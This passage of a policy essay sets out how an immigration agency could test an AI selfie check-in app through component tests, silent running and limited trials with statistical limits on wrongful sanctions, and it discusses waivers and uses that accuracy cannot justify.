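A new DHS directive, which took effect in September, encourages the department's agencies to share AI models with one another. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomes the possible gain in transparency but warns that one agency may adopt a model that another reviewed for a different mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

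### From the test bench to real sanctions

An agency can learn a good deal before it uses a system on anyone. Suppose it plans to require people awaiting immigration hearings to check in each week by taking a selfie in an app. Engineers can test the app on old and damaged phones, in dim rooms and over weak connections, and confirm that it uses the same software version and matching threshold that consumers used. These *component tests* cover premise 2, that the system is the same, and the physical side of premise 3, that the subjects and conditions are alike. They don't cover the subjects themselves or what an officer does after a missed check-in.

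If the agency has archived check-in photographs of people whose identity it has confirmed, testers can run the new matcher on them and count how many genuine pictures it rejects. This tests more of premise 3 because it uses the subjects' own faces, and it puts no one at new risk of a sanction. However, the people in the archive never agreed to the test, and the agency should restrict who sees their pictures. The results will overstate the matcher's accuracy if the old app saved only photographs it had accepted, because pictures taken in the darkest rooms and pictures of the faces that are hardest to match will be missing. They will also overstate it if the vendor has already trained its software on the same pictures, which Vought tells agencies to check.

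The agency needs volunteers to test how people manage the app during a shift at work, which photographs can't show. The best volunteers might be people who have recently finished supervision, because they are likely to have similar phones, jobs and homes to current subjects but no longer answer to the agency. Testers could offer a weekly bonus of $50 and withhold it if a check-in fails. That would give volunteers a reason to care, although losing $50 is far less serious than facing detention. The results should count anyone who quits in frustration as a failure.

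A trial like this tests how people behave under realistic conditions (premise 3) and whether they can work out how to report a fault (premise 5). It can't show whether they would dare to report one to an agency that could detain them.

In *silent running*, the system runs on current subjects, but nobody acts on its output. Subjects keep reporting in the old way while also using the app, and testers compare its results with what they know happened. This tests premises 2 and 3 on the right population, including people who would never volunteer. It is roughly what European law allows police to do without consent. But it leaves premises 4 and 5 untested, because errors have no consequences and nobody has to contest them. Subjects who know that their selfies don't count may take less care over them, which would make the app look worse than it is.

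Officers must not see the results during silent running. Froude argues that people can't unsee an AI's output, and an officer who reads that someone "missed" a check-in may treat that person differently without meaning to. But complete secrecy would sometimes be wrong. Suppose the agency's records list a woman as having missed an appointment, but the app has a selfie of her in the waiting room at the scheduled time. An independent monitor should be able to release that result before anyone detains her. The European exception rules out only negative effects, so it seems to allow this.

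Testing premise 4, about the harm errors cause, and the rest of premise 5, about correcting them, requires *limited use*, in which the output has real consequences for a small number of people. Someone outside the agency should review each proposed sanction before it takes effect, and subjects should be able to appeal quickly with help from a lawyer or advocate. Assigning people at random to the app or the old procedure would show what the app changes. By this stage premise 1 hardly matters, because the agency has its own record and no longer needs evidence from consumer use.

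If the agency offers an opt-out and 40% of people decline the app, the rest are volunteers again, and their results may not hold for everyone. But forcing an unproven system on people who could check in another way is hard to defend. The agency could offer the opt-out at first, ask a sample of those who decline why they did, and require separate evidence before making the app compulsory.

Even excellent results from limited use can mislead if the agency later drops the protections, as the Home Office largely did with the specialist checks on its interview summaries.

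### A plan for a check-in app

Suppose the agency supervises 20,000 people, each of whom would check in once a week. A *wrongful sanction* is a warning, tighter monitoring or detention imposed because the app rejected a genuine check-in. The agency must first decide how many wrongful sanctions it would tolerate, which is a moral and political choice. Say it consults subjects' lawyers as well as officers and settles on one person in 1,000 per year, or 20 people across the caseload.

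That limit determines what share of the app's mistakes staff must catch. If the app rejects 1% of genuine selfies, the average person has 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 wrongful rejections a year. To keep wrongful sanctions to 0.001 per person or less, at most one in 520 of these rejections can lead to a sanction, so officers and reviewers must catch about 99.8% of them.

Testers can measure the reviewers' error rate without endangering anyone. They add invented cases to the review queue, each describing a genuine check-in that the app rejected, and count how many the reviewers get wrong. By the rule of three, the reviewers would have to get about 1,560 of these cases right in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than one in 520. The method works only if the reviewers can't tell the invented cases from real ones.

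The agency can then measure the rate of wrongful sanctions directly through limited use. If 3,000 people used the app for a year without a wrongful sanction, the agency could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. But a good system will often fail a trial that allows no errors, and a larger trial can allow a few. The table compares three designs in which a system exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing.

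| Wrongful sanctions allowed | People needed for a year | Chance of passing if the true rate is one in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 55% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 87% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 98% |

Suppose the agency chooses to allow two. A year is the longest test Article 60 would permit, and 6,300 people is nearly a third of the caseload, which is hard to call "limited". Testing directly for a rare harm always exposes many people to the risk. That is a strong reason to run the easier tests first, so that a bad system fails before this stage.

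The plan works less well for small groups. Suppose 5% of the caseload has no fixed address, and they often have to take their selfies outdoors at night. A trial of 6,300 people would include about 315 of them. Even if none received a wrongful sanction, the upper limit for the group would be about 0.95%, more than nine times what the agency tolerates. Including 3,000 of them at their natural share would require a trial of 60,000 people, three times the whole caseload. Even enrolling all 1,000 people without an address would only lower the limit to about 0.3%.

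A one-year trial at this agency can't directly show that the app meets the standard for that group. Following the same 1,000 people for three years would add little, because it wouldn't test the app on anyone new. The agency could pool its results with those of others that use the same app and procedures. It could also measure rejections, which are much more common than sanctions. If silent running showed that the app rejected 3% of this group's selfies, each person would have about 1.56 rejections a year. The reviewers could then let through no more than one in 1,560 of those rejections. To show that they met this limit, they would have to review about 4,700 invented cases without a mistake. If the agency can't manage that, it should offer people without an address another way to check in, with no penalty for choosing it.

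The agency also needs a rule for stopping the trial. It could start with 300 people for three months and pause to investigate after any wrongful sanction. The chance of a pause would be about 78% if the true rate of wrongful sanctions were 2% a year, twenty times the limit, and 1.5% if the rate were 0.02% a year. Once the full trial begins, a third wrongful sanction ends it, because the app can no longer pass, and a single wrongful detention should end it too.

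Slow investigations would undermine this rule. With 6,300 people enrolled and a true rate of 2%, about ten people a month would receive a wrongful sanction. If confirming each one took 111 days, the median suspension for deactivated drivers in Seattle, nearly 40 more people would be wrongfully sanctioned between the third wrongful sanction and its confirmation. Investigators need to decide cases within days, and they should examine every sanction, not only those that are appealed.

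An agency keen to finish may also be tempted to declare success early. It might pass a system that has produced no wrongful sanctions when 3,000 people have completed a year, no more than one at about 4,700, or no more than two at 6,300. A system exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing any one of these checks, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one of the three. The agency should publish its rule in advance and stop early only for harm.

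These calculations assume that one person's wrongful sanction is unrelated to another's. A server failure on a Monday night could break that assumption by causing hundreds of wrongful rejections at once. A simple precaution would be to cancel all sanctions from any day when the rejection rate doubles.

### When current practice is worse

An official might object that this plan would keep out tools that are better than the agency's current methods. Suppose officers with paper sign-in sheets wrongly sanction 1% of people a year, and the app would reduce this to 0.3%. The app would fail the one-in-1,000 test, but refusing it would mean about 140 more wrongful sanctions a year among 20,000 people. This worry is realistic, because British officers' mistakes about the ages of young asylum seekers show that unaided human judgement can be very poor.

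The objection is a good one against any fixed limit, but the agency could answer it by randomly assigning people to the app or the sign-in sheets and adopting the app if it does clearly better. A trial of about 4,200 people, half in each group, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.3%. The earlier plan required 6,300 people. The agency would also have to measure its existing errors, which few agencies do.

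Beating current practice may still be too low a standard. If the sign-in sheets fail mostly because people misunderstand letters in English, a translated text message might prevent more wrongful sanctions than the app and cost less. A fair test would compare the app with the best alternative the agency could realistically adopt, including no check-ins for people who pose little risk.

Agencies may also use a procedure more often if it is cheaper. If the app has 30% of the old error rate per check-in but the agency moves from monthly to weekly check-ins, total errors rise by about 30%. A trial should therefore compare harm per person over a year and account for any planned change in the number of check-ins.

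Under Vought's memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must generally publish a summary of the reasons. This is reasonable for emergencies, but "critical operations" could cover a great deal of immigration enforcement. If the agency justifies a waiver by claiming that the tool is an improvement, the published reasons therefore need to include figures on current errors.

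### Uses that accuracy can't justify

Other critics would object that the whole plan is too permissive. A perfect face matcher could identify everyone at a peaceful protest, and a perfect address finder could lead agents to a woman whose deportation would return her to her persecutors. Greater accuracy makes these harms more likely, but the formula for expected harm excludes them because it counts only errors.

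This objection is correct about some uses, and European law partly reflects it. Article 60 leaves the AI Act's list of prohibited practices in place, so no test result can make a banned use lawful. DHS also forbids its staff to use AI for improper large-scale surveillance or predictions of emotional state or future behaviour. However, Wilkinson reports that the new directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which gives some protection, but Bowman argues that a rule that provides for its own waiver is not a rule.

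An agency should settle whether it may use a system before it recruits anyone to test it. Testing a use that should never happen exposes people to risk for no benefit, and a successful trial can make the use look respectable. Some questions of legitimacy must wait, however, because they depend on the evidence. For example, a judge might accept location monitoring in place of detention if false alerts were rare, but reject it if they regularly sent people back to jail.

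Opponents of a system that is already running also have reason to want it tested, even if they think no result could justify using it. A public error rate would give someone accused of missing a check-in better grounds to challenge the accusation while the debate over whether to use the system continues.
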